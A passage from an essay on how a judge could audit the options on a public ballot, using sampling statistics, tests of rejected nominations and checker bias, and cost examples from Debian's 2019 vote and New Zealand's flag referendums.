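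With 1,000 people, chance can move each percentage by about three points either way. A sample that size would almost certainly detect M's lead of 63 to 37 over S. It would reverse M's lead of 55 to 45 over L less than once in 1,000 tries, while a sample of 100 would reverse it about once in six. The judge should treat a majority below about 53 percent as too close to call. In real procedures, the options have no agreed positions on a scale, so the judge would usually know the size of the majority but not the drafter's gain.

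The sample's members will have studied the texts for two days, which alone might make them differ from voters. The judge can check this by comparing how the two groups ranked the options they share. If voters and the sample both prefer S to D by about 55 to 45, a preference for M in the sample probably reflects the missing option. If the two groups also disagree about S and D, the extra study may explain the difference.

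This test would miss a biased eligibility check. If the checkers had rejected M, the sample would see only D, L and S. The sample would choose L, L would also win on the official ballot, and the judge would find nothing wrong.

### Checking the rejected nominations and the reasons

To cover that gap, the judge could ask the sample to compare the official winner with each nomination that failed the eligibility test. A majority for M over L would be a reason to reopen M's rejection. It would not prove bias, because a popular procedure can still be dangerous. A majority is also more likely to arise by chance when there are many comparisons. If 40 rejected nominations were all exactly as popular as the winner, about one would still win more than 53 percent of the sample against it.

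Organisers should publish reasons for every exclusion so that the judge can see whether the checkers applied the same standard to everyone. But the reasons can all be accurate even if the checkers searched some texts harder than others. To test for this, the judge could insert the same hidden flaw into copies of the drafter's text and a rival's, remove the names, and give the copies to different panels of checkers. If checkers repeatedly found the flaw only in the rival's text, they would be searching that text harder. They might recognise a well-known draft even without its name, so a good result would be only partly reassuring.

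Counting the options that came from outside the drafter is easier but much less informative. In Debian's 2019 vote, five of the seven options came from ordinary members, yet one of the leader's two options, B, won. That alone doesn't suggest steering, since B beat every other option. The count can also be high when the drafter has kept control. If the ballot contained D, S and two outside options at 8 and 9, two of the three proposals would come from outsiders, and S would still win. The judge should therefore ask who paid for each option and how far its contents differ from the drafter's.

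None of these tests covers an option that nobody managed to nominate, which was the complaint about Debian's hurried vote. The petition rules partly address this, because each committee first files an outline with 1,000 signatures. The sample could also rank the outlines of committees that ran out of money or time. If the sample preferred one of these outlines to the winner, the signature threshold or the calendar might be at fault. However, people would be judging an unfinished text and could miss problems that they would notice in a full procedure.

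The judge should run as many of these tests as possible before the ballot is printed, when a missing option is still easy to add. Adding the fifth flag late cost New Zealand NZ$263,000, mostly for reprinting. Scaled to an electorate of 50 million, that is about US$2.5 million. If the judge finds the problem only after the vote, the developer should not implement the winner until voters have chosen between it and the missing option. At the per-voter cost of New Zealand's second flag vote, this extra vote would cost the same electorate about US$57 million.
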